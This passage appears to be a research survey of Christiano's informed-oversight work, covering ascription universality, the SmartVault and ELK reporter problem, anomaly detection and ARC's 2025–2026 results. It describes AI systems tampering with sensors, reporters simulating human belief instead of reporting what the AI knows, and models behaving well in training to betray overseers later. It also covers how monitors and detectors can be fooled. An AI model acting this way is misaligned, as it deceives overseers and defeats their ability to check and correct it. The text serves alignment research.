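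The second program simulates physics. It might simulate a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob inside, and read its answer from the final state. The overseer can test the physical laws in the same way as the axioms. The overseer would then know where the atoms go, but not whether Alice is angry with Bob, which the simulation might know under a reasonable method of ascribing knowledge.

The overseer needs a bridging hypothesis, which is a proposed correspondence between the variables of one model and the concepts of another. For example, the overseer might propose that a certain cluster of atoms is Alice and that a certain pattern in her brain is anger. If this hypothesis implies that she shouted at noon, and a recording from the room confirms that she did, the hypothesis becomes more credible. The overseer proposes many hypotheses and keeps those that best explain what it already knows about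 people.

This is ontology identification again, but now the overseer has to do it. The programmers in the diamond story had to find only one concept in the agent's model, while the overseer has to find every concept that matters for judging the agent's action, and may have to start again when the agent learns new variables. But the overseer is much more capable than the programmers, and can study the data used to select f. Christiano also hoped that the search would not be much harder than the original search for f. The low-level physics was selected because it explains high-level facts, so it must already encode part of the correspondence.

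An incorrect rule for linking physical facts to human concepts can also fit the evidence. For example, the rule "Alice is happy when the atoms of her face form a smile" will agree with most of what an observer sees, but it will fail when she is pretending to be happy.

The third program uses reasoning that people would find alien. It forecasts whether the stock market will rise today by filling in a large square table of numbers, A, and reporting the number in the top left corner. Each row i stands for a statement about the world, X(i), and X(0) is "the market will rise", but the program doesn't include a list of which statement belongs to which row. The entry A(i, j) functions as the probability that X(i) and X(j) are both true, so A(i, i) is the probability of X(i) alone.

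The program constrains the table with rules that such probabilities must satisfy. If today's news implies that X(1) is true, then A(1, j) must equal A(j, j). If X(2) and X(3) together imply X(4), then A(2, 3) cannot exceed A(2, 4). The table must also be positive semidefinite, which means that no weighted sum of the statements (counting true as 1 and false as 0) has a negative expected square. Many tables satisfy these rules, and the program picks the one with the largest determinant, a single number computed from the whole table.

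An overseer can easily confirm that the forecasts in the top left corner are good. But suppose A(17, 17) is 0.96 and X(17) is "a large bank is insolvent". The overseer sees the 0.96 without a label. To interpret it, the overseer has to search for an assignment of statements to rows under which the rules make sense.

Christiano hoped that a careful Bayesian would also learn when to trust such an assignment. The Bayesian could explain the program's success with two separate claims, one about why the table obeys the rules and another about why it predicts well. Or it could explain both with the single claim that, under this assignment, tables with larger determinants describe the real world better. If the two separate claims take 40 bits each to state, the single claim takes 60, and each extra bit halves the prior probability, then the single claim starts out about a million times as likely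 as the two together. Christiano called this discussion speculative, and he had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that would apply to it.

He was less worried about programs that design other programs. If f designs a new method g, an overseer that dominates f also knows why f expects g to work, and can start evaluating g from those reasons. The harder cases are programs that work for reasons no person or program has written down.

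### What an explanation has to supply

The equation in the definition must hold for every X, so the overseer needs every fact reflected in the agent's computation that bears on the action's value. An explanation that correctly gives the agent's main reason is not enough if it omits a side effect that the computation also reflects. The overseer expresses its beliefs by answering questions in its own language, so it needs the facts in that language, or at least in terms from which it can work out the consequences it cares about. The judge must have reason to trust the overseer's answers, so the explanation must include grounds for believing it. Since A[C] is only slightly more powerful than C, producing and checking the explanation cannot take much more computation than running the agent.

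The engineers at the chemical plant would not understand the statement "*q* is 0.83 tonight," even if it is true. They would understand "These settings will damage people's lungs," but would have no more reason to believe it than the opposite claim. A good explanation would add that high values of *q* preceded lung disease in the hospital records, and that the link holds in years that the agent did not train on. If that analysis takes a month and the agent changes the settings daily, the explanation takes too long to produce.

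The overseer could extract the explanation from the agent's parameters and training data instead of relying on the agent to provide it, since the agent may have a reason to withhold it, as Saunders pointed out. But people have disagreed about how much of the agent the overseer would have to understand to do this.

### Ramanujan and reverse engineering

Alex Zhu gave the dispute its best-known example in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019). The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan recorded nearly 3,900 results, many of which came to him in flashes of insight. Someone once asked him about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. He had to find n and the house for which the numbers to the left have the same sum as the numbers to the right. The answer is house 204 on a street of 288, which anyone can check by adding (each side comes to 20,706).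 Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved the problem for every possible length of street, and said he had known at once that the answer would take that form.

Zhu accepted that explicit reasoning in small steps can verify results like Ramanujan's, since mathematicians have now proved nearly all of them. But he saw no reason to think it could reproduce the intuitions behind them, and he knew of no later mathematician who had reasoned in Ramanujan's style. If an AI theorem prover thought like Ramanujan, a team of people who reason in words might not know everything it knew.

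Wei Dai guessed that the team would have to reverse-engineer the prover, work out why it succeeds, and then reason in the same way. He doubted that a budget of *kn* would be enough. Understanding an opaque algorithm may require new theory, such as an account of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. The resources required could grow much faster than those needed to run the prover.

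More broadly, Dai concluded that an overseer who understood everything a model was doing at each step of its training would in effect be programming it by hand, through many small adjustments. That would be a slow way to write software, and it seems unlikely to compete with ordinary machine learning.

Christiano replied that an overseer may use an intuition simply because it works. If people have checked a thousand of the prover's theorems and found them all true, the overseer can trust the next one because of that record. The overseer needs more than such a record only when the same intuitions reflect further facts that nobody can check in this way.

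Even then, the record may help. The overseer can compare the hypothesis that the prover's statements are true with the hypothesis that they are true only where people can check them. Both fit the record perfectly, so it doesn't change their relative odds. If the first was eight times as likely at the start, the second still has a probability of 1/9, or about 11%. Dai worried that the figure could be almost 50%, which is far too high for a scheme that relies on such judgements many times. Christiano questioned the 50%, but even at 11%, the chance that ten independent judgements of this kind are all sound is only 31%.

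The record does not help against a prover that tells the truth to earn trust it plans to exploit later. To dominate such a prover, the overseer has to know about the plan.

Dai then asked whether the overseer could learn only enough to be sure that a model was not doing anything malign. Christiano answered with the narrower demand he had illustrated with linear regression, and added that it covers all the facts the model knows, whether or not they relate to malice. The engineers at the plant, for instance, need to know what *q* stands for, but not the formula that computes it from several hundred readings.

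This answers part of Dai's objection, because the overseer no longer has to rebuild the agent's reasoning from scratch. But it doesn't show that the overseer can find the meaning of a learned variable with little work, as the hoped-for budget of *kn* requires.

### Whose trust, and which beliefs?

Domination depends on who is assessing it. The equation requires the assessor to adopt the overseer's estimate of every quantity, so the overseer has to know every fact the assessor knows. If the assessor has just thought of a random number, the equation fails for that number. A debate that Christiano judges could be universal from his own viewpoint, but a debate that Alice judges could be universal from his viewpoint only if he believed that Alice knew everything he knew.

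A reader suggested a weaker condition, that learning Φ should not change the judge's mind once the judge has the overseer's estimate of X. Christiano found that this doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the judge knows a coin landed heads and the overseer doesn't. X is the weight of the first box if the coin landed heads and of the second box if tails. The overseer knows the boxes weigh 20 and 10 kilograms, so it estimates X at 15. If Φ reveals the overseer's estimates for the two boxes, the judge will change its estimate of X to 20, although the agent knows nothing that the overseer doesn't.

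Relying on a judge also limits what anyone can promise. Engineers may sincerely believe that their AI serves its users well, while users with other beliefs disagree. A judge who knows little chemistry may expect good results from an AI when a chemist can see that it is about to cause a disaster. Christiano thought people should still find such a judge's approval fairly reassuring, and he hoped that a better definition, based on justified belief, would remove the need for a judge. He also noted that philosophers have long worked on justified belief without making the kind of progress this definition would require.

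Relying on such a judge is least reassuring when there is a concept gap. A judge who learns that the agent has computed a *q* of 0.83, but doesn't know what *q* means, will not change any estimate about lungs unless a reasonable method of ascription turns the 0.83 into a belief about lung disease. Whether the ignorant engineers dominate their agent therefore depends on the meaning of "reasonable", a word Christiano left undefined and called the biggest source of informality in his proposal.

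One critic argued that nobody can fill this gap by looking at behaviour. He had shown that an agent's preferences cannot in general be deduced from its actions, even with a simplicity assumption, because the observer must also decide which actions are mistakes. The same seems to be true of beliefs, so an interpreter would be assigning beliefs to the agent rather than discovering them. Christiano's definition avoids part of this problem because it covers all reasonable interpretations instead of requiring a single correct one. But it still matters which interpretations count as reasonable. If the standard is too strict, the engineers pass the test while knowing nothing about the danger. If it is too loose, a simulation of atoms counts as knowing everything that follows from their positions, and no practical overseer can pass.

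Another difficulty is deciding what to count as the agent. In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Hubinger (2019) imagined replacing a deceptive program with a table of the answers it would have given. The table takes the same harmful actions but does no thinking that could reveal a hidden belief, so an overseer who studies only the table could wrongly conclude that it is safe. Christiano agreed that the table is easy to dominate, and said that the overseer should try to dominate the training process that produced it. Hubinger noted that this is a heavy demand, because even if researchers could make every part of a trained model transparent, they might also need to make its training transparent.

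### Would the AI's concepts translate at all?

Bridging hypotheses help only if an AI's thoughts can be expressed in human terms. Yudkowsky doubts that they can. In *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect catastrophe (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022, revised 2025), he writes that the contents of an AI's mind are very likely so alien that little would translate well into human thinking, even if researchers could interpret the numbers that encode them.

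He also thinks that people could not get around this by checking the AI's proposals. Nobody fully understands the world in which a plan takes effect, and people could foresee every effect of an AI's actions only if it were much weaker than they are in that field. He compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part of a correct drawing and still not see why the air comes out cold, because they don't know the physics. They could at least build one and feel the air, but some of the plans that worry Yudkowsky would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from the result.

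Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky was far too confident. He argued that in almost every field of research and development, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. He also thought it unclear that AI systems would be so alien. They may learn much of how to think by predicting people, and build most of their scientific knowledge through explicit inquiry that a human scientist would recognise. Because they are fast and cheap, they could transform the world well before they needed to understand much of it better than people do.

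The argument that checking work is easier than doing it is weaker when applied to informed oversight. Most experience in research comes from engineers who weren't trying to fool their reviewers, or from faults that showed up in use. In Christiano's plagiarism example, checking the essay takes far more work than copying it. His reply gives a reason to expect that many useful tasks will be safe to oversee, but not that an overseer will dominate a capable agent.

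He conceded much of this in a footnote. An AI might tamper with sensors by exploiting facts so unfamiliar that people could not recognise the tampering even after studying the plan for a very long time. Human-style science, even if automated, might also be much less efficient than training opaque models. In that case, AI systems will inevitably understand things that people don't, even if those systems are trying to help. The two men agree that the concept gap is possible, but disagree about how wide it will be and how much useful work AI can do before it matters.

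Their wider disagreement follows the same lines. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes him as optimistic about verification and interpretability, and MIRI as pessimistic about both. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky complained that he could see no concrete setup in which all the parts of the plan worked at once. Ascription universality doesn't provide such a setup, but it clarifies what one would have to achieve.

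In 2024 Yudkowsky described the mismatch as a matter of degree. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, and expected its concepts to match human ones fairly well where they serve only to predict the natural world. He expected a worse match for concepts about possible actions, and the worst for concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works. "Easy to understand" is one of these, and he thinks human values are too. The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that an AI that predicts people may well need a concept of what they find easy to understand, even if it never applies that concept to itself. If so, a search for bridging hypotheses could find that concept.

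In December 2022, Christiano and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture, discussed in writing how an overseer might keep up with a growing agent. They considered a single network with two outputs, a planner and a supervisor. The planner proposes plans, and earns reward when people, with the supervisor's help, judge a plan's consequences to be good. The supervisor answers questions about what the plans will do, and earns reward when people judge its answers to be accurate. Both learn from the same data.

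Alfour imagined a supervisor that can judge effects up to a day ahead, so the planner learns to avoid plans that go wrong within a day. If the planner then becomes able to plan years ahead, it proposes a plan that will go wrong much later, and the supervisor approves it. Christiano asked what would give the planner this foresight without also giving it to the supervisor, which shares the planner's data and inner layers. Alfour suggested that the planner might go online, search for new techniques and keep the ones that worked, but the supervisor would see those results too.

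Alfour also worried that the relevant thinking might move out of the network, because an AI that keeps notes on the internet and uses other software becomes part of a larger system. Both men accepted that a network with only pencil and paper could end up disempowering everyone without representing that fact internally. An overseer who dominated only the network would miss this, so the computation to be dominated has to include the notes and tools as well as the training. Christiano objected that this only moves the problem to the larger system, since someone still has to explain why that system would be hard to align.

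A supervisor that shares a network with the planner won't necessarily use what the planner knows. Christiano argued that training can always find a supervisor that reports the planner's implicit beliefs, and will settle on a different one only if it scores better. But the scores come from people, who may prefer the answer they would have given themselves. He said his research concentrated on this case, in which the planner implicitly understands a consequence but the supervisor answers without using that knowledge.

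## Thought experiments about reporting an AI's knowledge in human concepts

An earlier essay, *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020), describes the same failure using an imagined model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. Anyone can test its predictions by listening to her. To predict well, the model may have built a detailed representation of her thoughts. But nobody can compare a description of her thoughts with the thoughts themselves, so nobody can train the model on descriptions known to be correct.

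Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it using other accessible information. He also counts any other information provided by the simplest model that gives the checkable answers. For example, a physics simulation that correctly predicts the next day may also correctly predict the next year. Everything else is inaccessible. The figures on a bank statement are accessible, but how much money the account really holds may not be.

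Trainers could reward the model for answers that sound plausible and fit together. But when someone asks whether Alice is happy, the model can predict which answer that person would find most believable. It already predicts human reactions well, while answering honestly requires new machinery for putting Alice's thoughts into words.

People could try to manage with accessible information alone. Christiano compares this to a company that makes every decision by A/B testing, trying two options and keeping whichever scores better on something easy to measure. The company would use up whatever it couldn't measure, such as the quality of its code and the goodwill of its customers, and competitors with more complete information would beat it. He also argues that an AI can't look after people without access to how well things are really going for them, whereas any ambitious long-term goal that happens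 to be accessible is enough to make it dangerous.

### The SmartVault

At the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation he heads, Christiano turned the problem into a thought experiment about a burglary. He and his colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond with a camera and many locks and other devices. Only an AI can coordinate the devices. Inside the AI, a learned model called the predictor takes in the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record if the AI carries them out. People rate predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions that lead to a video they would rate highly.

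Most of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge each one only by the video. A search through enough sequences may find one in which a photograph of the diamond is hung in front of the lens while a robber leaves with the real one. Extra cameras would make this harder, but the owners would have to keep adding safeguards as their own security system found new ways to fool them.

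The predictor's computation could hardly predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond unless it somehow represented the photograph. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. People cannot supply correct answers for cases of undetectable tampering, but they could label cases in which a weak AI runs the vault and does only things they can understand. Christiano and colleagues hope that a reporter that learns to answer easy questions truthfully will keep doing so when the questions become hard.

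Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's conclusions into human concepts. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

Suppose the predictor divides the vault and its surroundings into small cells and gives each a probability of containing the diamond. For one proposed plan, the probabilities for the cells inside the vault add up to 2%, and most of the rest lies along the road out of town. The predictor also gives a 97% chance that the camera will show the diamond on its pedestal, because the plan includes the photograph. When someone asks whether the diamond is in the vault, the direct translator adds up the probabilities for the cells inside it and answers 2%. The human simulator reasons as a careful viewer of the video would and answers 99%.

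In a training case from a quiet night, the probabilities for the cells inside the vault add up to 99%, the video shows the diamond, and both reporters answer 99%. When a robber carries the diamond off in full view, both answer 1%. A common scoring rule gives a reporter a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the labelled answer. Both reporters get a penalty of 0.01 on every case, so training does not favour the translator, however many cases people label.

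Mistaken labels make the problem worse. If one training case in 1,000 is a theft that fooled the person labelling it, the simulator repeats the mistake and its loss is still 0.01. The translator's answer of 2% has a loss of 3.9, which raises its average loss from 0.010 to 0.014. Training then favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside because the problem is already hard when every label is correct.

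"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" examines possible solutions through a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a situation in which it would produce a reporter that misstates what the AI knows. One plausible failure is enough to reject the method, even if it is unlikely, because the goal is a method that will still work on AI systems far more capable than people. To win, the breaker has to show that the AI understands the question and knows the right answer but gives a plainly wrong one. Cases where the right answer is open to dispute, such as whether something counts as theft, don't qualify.

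The breaker usually assumes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues accept that real networks are messier, but see no reason why that would make honesty easier to train.

### Improving the overseer

In the first few attempts, the builder trains the reporter on labels from someone who knows more than an ordinary viewer. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person who watches the video, and then label the case. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that people could discover. The operator finds flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. The viewer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, checks for those and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the viewer disagrees with the operator's label, so training penalises it.

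The breaker responds with a better simulator that checks for all hundred flaws before it answers. It agrees with every label the operator can produce, because the operator can use only tricks that people understand. It would still miss an attack on a computer's memory that exploits physics no human knows.

The builder could therefore extend what people understand, using AI assistants trained through debate or iterated amplification. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work. The assistants run experiments, propose theories and honestly explain their findings to an operator, who then labels the cases. The remaining difficulty is that automated science may be much less efficient than training, as Christiano also conceded in his reply to Yudkowsky. A successor to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, might cost much less to train than a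 system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does.

Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives another example, a world with machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. Its inhabitants could train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions and accurately predict positions many days ahead, long before they had a theory of gravity.

Suppose the predictor costs $100 million to train, and automated science would need $10 billion to catch up with it. A developer willing to spend an extra 20% on safety can pay for 0.2% of that science. The reporter can then learn to simulate a person who has studied only that 0.2%, and nobody involved would notice that it wasn't reporting what the predictor knows.

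Imitative generalisation tries to avoid the effort of doing science by applying machine learning to human beliefs. Developers first train a model of how a person, with AI help, would predict events after adopting any given change to their own Bayes net. They then search for the change that leads to the best predictions. If the search uses as much compute as the predictor, it should find a model that predicts about as well and that a person could use. That person could then operate the vault with tricks that no scientist had discovered, and label the results.

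But the search rewards accurate predictions of the video and doesn't preserve the meaning of words, so the best net it can find may have no node for "diamond" or "robber". A person who adopted this net could predict every pixel without being able to say whether anybody had stolen anything. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. The overseer now has the predictor's entire model, but it is unlabelled, like Christiano's table of stock-market forecasts, so the overseer still has to find out which pattern of variables corresponds to a diamond.

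The AI's concepts may be finer or broader than ours. It might track only atoms or fields, like the program that simulated a room. Or it might forecast society decades ahead from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. It would then have no ready answer to a question about one person's wishes.

Christiano and colleagues were most concerned about messier variables that people would not recognise as concepts. They pointed to the language models of 2021, in which people could recognise some structures but many others were unrecognisable. They had little idea how much of the overall difficulty came from ontology identification, and said it might be 50% or 5%.

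### Penalties and prizes

If labels cannot separate the two reporters, training might still favour the translator because the two work differently. Developers can add a penalty to the training score for a feature that only the simulator has.

One candidate is complexity. The simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a rule for finding each concept. But the translator grows with the predictor, whereas the simulator's size depends on people. Suppose a model of human reasoning takes 10 million bits to describe. If the predictor represents solid objects, a rule for finding the diamond might take only 1,000 bits, making the translator much simpler. If the predictor represents only fields, the rule has to define atoms, molecules and gemstones in terms of them. That might take 50 million bits, which would make the simulator simpler.

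A penalty on computing time is more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to reason through the evidence again. But a predictor with 10 trillion nodes may spread the diamond's location across so many nodes that extracting it takes longer than reasoning about one video as a person would. The penalty would then help only if training included cases that were hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. A message in an unbreakable code would not be suitable, because neither could decode it. Christiano and colleagues did not rule out that someone could find suitable cases.

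They also considered penalizing the reporter for using anything the predictor computes late, because the predictor computes the video last. Suppose a robber rigs the camera to show a safe diamond indefinitely, and will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has computed that the camera is rigged, it has enough information to determine what people will believe, but not yet whether the theft will happen. The reporter with the lowest penalty answers using only what has been computed by that point, and reports that the diamond is safe.

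In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, of which 32 won between $5,000 and $20,000. Another 24 received $1,000 each, and the awards totaled $274,000. A winning proposal had to overcome the counterexamples the judges had already listed. The judges then described a new counterexample for each family of winning proposals.

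One winning proposal was to penalise answers that change suddenly. Suppose a robber blocks the camera with a screen that shows a film of the untouched room. Raising the screen takes one second on the first attempt and half as long each time after that, until it goes up between two frames and the camera doesn't record the movement. The simulator's answer then jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing in the world has changed. The translator's answer stays the same, so the penalty should favour it. This works if small changes in the predictor's internal state correspond to small changes in the world. It could fail if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, because inserting the word "not" would be a small change that reverses a belief.

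Other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. A reporter could exploit this by using its answers as a code. When nobody can check the answer to a question, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon, the reporter can choose whichever answer gives the second AI more information.

Another suggestion resembles Christiano's own plan to strengthen the overseer at each stage. Developers collect judgements from a series of increasingly careful overseers, H(1) to H(N), and hope the reporter will extrapolate from them to the truth. The reporter may instead learn to imitate H(M), an overseer who is somewhat more careful than any in the series but who still misses some kinds of tampering.

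The breaker's cases show that these methods could fail, but not how often they would. Ordinary training might produce direct translators most of the time. The next section covers a different kind of evidence, an impossibility theorem from 2026.

### How much has to be translated?

Christiano and colleagues concentrated on "narrow" questions rather than asking the reporter to translate everything. These questions already make sense to people and would have a clear answer for anyone who knew the facts. At the chemical plant, the engineers would ask whether people downwind will get ill, and the reporter would not have to explain *q*.

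Even a mistaken concept can be good enough for a narrow question. Suppose people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while their AI represents viruses. If a guest brings flu to a party and others catch it, the AI should agree that miasma was present, since people use the word for whatever normally makes illness spread this way. If somebody poisoned everyone on the guest list, the AI should say that miasma was not the cause.

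Answers to such questions may be enough to keep people safe while they work out what they want. Each person would judge only the near future, by choosing which possible future version of themselves they trust to make the next decision. That version would choose the same way, and after many steps somebody might understand enough to judge consequences that nobody can evaluate today.

This requires much less of an overseer than epistemic domination, which covers every quantity that the agent's computation reflects. It doesn't remove the ontology mismatch, because "ill" may be as hard to find in the AI's model as "diamond". The series of choices may also go wrong gradually. Christiano and colleagues accept that a narrow reporter might not reveal tiny machines in Bob's brain that affect which number he says when someone asks for a random one. People expect no explanation for that choice beyond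 chance. Many small influences like this could change Bob's character without the reporter ever giving a false answer. The researchers hoped to address such subtle manipulation separately.

A more optimistic reply is that people would recognise the correct translation when they saw it. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens simulating our universe give us the code and the program that turns it into pictures. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover the code's rules independently, but if they could watch it run, they might match it to everyday life in a few years. The correct match might be obvious once they had it.

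Codebreaking gives some support to this idea. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, yet about 30 letters of English are usually enough to identify the right one, because the wrong keys produce gibberish. A bad translation of an AI's model might also produce gibberish, but the human simulator does not. It resembles a codebreaker who ignores the message and writes down what the general expects to hear. The overseer would therefore have to check that the translation uses the parts of the model that represent the diamond. This is feasible if the translation rule is short, but much harder if it is as large as the model.

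Christiano and colleagues wanted a description of how people would recognise the right answer for any model, rather than just the hope that they would. Probing experiments, which look for facts in a network's internal activity, can at least test whether existing models contain simple counterparts of human concepts.

The reporter has a smaller job than automated science or interpretability, the study of how trained networks work. To reject a plan, an overseer has to learn that the diamond will be gone, but not how the robber fooled the camera. If people could turn the planetary network into Newton's laws, they would hardly need a reporter. But automated science was also one of the builder's proposals, and it failed because it would take too many resources, even assuming it worked. The objection that the whole problem is just automated science or interpretability applies better to the Center's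 later research, which has concentrated on explaining networks.

### Checking whether the reasons have changed

An overseer might be able to avoid translating the AI's knowledge into human concepts by looking for predictions produced in an unusual way. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) sets out this approach. Developers collect many cases in which the camera shows the diamond and nobody has tampered with anything. They look for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights and inputs, of why it predicts pictures of a diamond so regularly. When the AI proposes a new plan, they check whether that explanation still applies, and treat the plan as suspicious if it doesn't.

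Suppose the predictor simulates atoms and light. The normal explanation for an unchanging picture of the diamond might be that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even a copy accurate to the last atom doesn't fit the normal explanation. A diamond's atoms usually stay in place because small disturbances cannot shift them, but the swap is a large disturbance that happened to leave the arrangement unchanged.

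The chemical plant's engineers could ask why the model predicts normal hospital records for the next ten years. In the past, the records were normal because people were well. Under a new plan, the records might look normal because sick people were going to a hospital in another town. The engineers could learn that the reason was unusual without understanding any of the model's variables, but they would still have to find out whether it was bad.

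Let f(x) be the quantity to explain, with an average of E[f] over the trusted cases. For a new input x\*, the method estimates how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] the normal reasons account for. Suppose f is 1 if the camera still shows the diamond in the morning and 0 if it doesn't, and the camera shows it on 60% of trusted nights, so E[f] = 0.6. The new plan has f(x\*) = 1, a difference of 0.4. If better locks account for 0.35 of this, only 0.05 remains to explain. If the plan leaves the locks open, the normal reasons might contribute −0.5, so something else must have contributed 0.9.

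The same method might catch an AI that behaves well during training in order to betray its developers later. The normal explanation for why its answers vary in training is that its beliefs about the world vary. That explanation would not cover its answers during the betrayal, which vary because it has decided to deceive.

The method depends on a good definition of "explanation". Researchers have little hope of proving that a large network will behave in a certain way, so the Center has been developing heuristic explanations. With these, researchers estimate a network's behaviour from its structure, and assume that two things are independent unless someone points out a connection between them. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities separately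 takes about 3 million trials, while waiting to observe a catastrophe would take around 10^18. If someone then shows that two of the conditions always occur together, the estimate rises to 10^−12.

People may be unable to read these explanations. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center expects some to be as large and incomprehensible as the networks they describe, and expects an algorithm to use the explanations to produce estimates. Overseers would then have to trust the algorithm without understanding the basis for its estimates.

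Matolcsi (2025), a former researcher at the Center, doubts that anomaly detection can draw the right distinctions. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he imagines a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in the trusted cases. The AI shoots them down with its own swarm, and the diamond drops back into place. The camera shows the diamond for a very unusual reason, but nothing is wrong. Matolcsi suspected that even an unfamiliar type of drill would cause a false alarm, while his former colleagues thought it would take something stranger. They could not settle this without a working algorithm.

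With a looser definition of the usual reason, overseers might miss real betrayals. An AI that wants power may behave well in training because this helps it gain power, and later turn on its developers for the same reason.

To reduce false alarms, the Center proposed looking for the odd results that incomplete tampering tends to produce. If the AI leaves out half the steps of an honest plan, the robber may get the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. If it leaves out half the steps of a plan to fool two cameras, one may show the diamond while the other shows an empty pedestal. A prediction of such a contradiction for some subset of the steps would therefore reveal the tampering.

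Matolcsi liked the idea but saw several problems. A plan with 40 steps has about a trillion subsets, though a clever search might not have to try them all. An AI could also hire people to do the tampering, and if the AI left out a step, they would probably do either the whole job or none of it. If a robber attacks the cameras while an honest AI defends them, removing half of the defence also makes the cameras disagree. The Center had no solution to this last problem.

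### Progress in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Center reorganised its research around a goal that is easier to test, called the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs. With 1/ε² inputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. The principle is a conjecture that every network has a short explanation that lets an algorithm do at least as well in about the same time, without relying on samples. In the version that matters most in practice, developers can also find the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself.

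The algorithm has to be "mechanistic", a word the Alignment Research Center has not fully defined. Suppose a network takes inputs of *n* bits, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then tries a hundred inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1, but a mechanistic algorithm would give 100/2^*n*, because nothing in its explanation implies that the other inputs behave the same way. This is useful when an AI may behave well only on the inputs people check.

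Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved the goal for simple networks with random weights. Their algorithm starts with a statistical description of the inputs and works out how each layer changes it, tracking averages, covariances and more complicated relationships between neurons. To reach a mean squared error of order ε² on a network of fixed depth with *n* neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε², while the algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε², provided the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions.

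In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it outperformed sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was greatest for rare outputs, which matter most for preventing catastrophes. But these networks were random and had not learned anything, so they had no knowledge for a reporter to translate.

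Trained networks have proved much harder. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Researchers at the Center fully explained one with 10 parameters, including why it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 attempts. They more or less understand another with 32. They have not yet explained one with 432 parameters, far fewer than the billions in a large language model. This network is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons compute, but could not use this to estimate its accuracy as well as they could by sampling.

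In *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Center presented his team's experiments on estimating how often small language models, with one to four layers, produce rare outputs. Methods that examined the models' internals did better than plain sampling, but more sophisticated methods that ignored the internals did better still.

Anomaly detection has progressed least. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer writes that nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he cannot begin to explain how it would work. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the Center has mostly set anomaly detection aside while it studies why trained models perform well. Winer also says the Center doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding the structure in a trained network and using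 it to improve an estimate.

Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, describes the research as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity through training, to which he gives less than even odds. He estimates that the Center has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

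Success would still leave part of the informed oversight problem unsolved. The current plan is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and then train the model to lower that estimate. This requires a detector that recognises catastrophes, but a model smarter than the detector might find catastrophic actions that the detector would classify as safe. Winer thinks the most neglected part of the Center's research is the question of what to align a model to.

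## Theorems about overseers who know less than the AI

Christiano and colleagues tested training methods one at a time, by describing a situation in which each would fail. A theorem can cover a whole class of methods, but only where its assumptions hold. For informed oversight, the assumptions about which concepts the AI and its overseers share need the most scrutiny.

### Perfect feedback without honesty

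Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the problem of the honest reporter in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the world with a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with extra nodes for the agent's decisions and for the reward it receives in training. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides. Anything the agent cannot observe is latent for it, and likewise for the developers.

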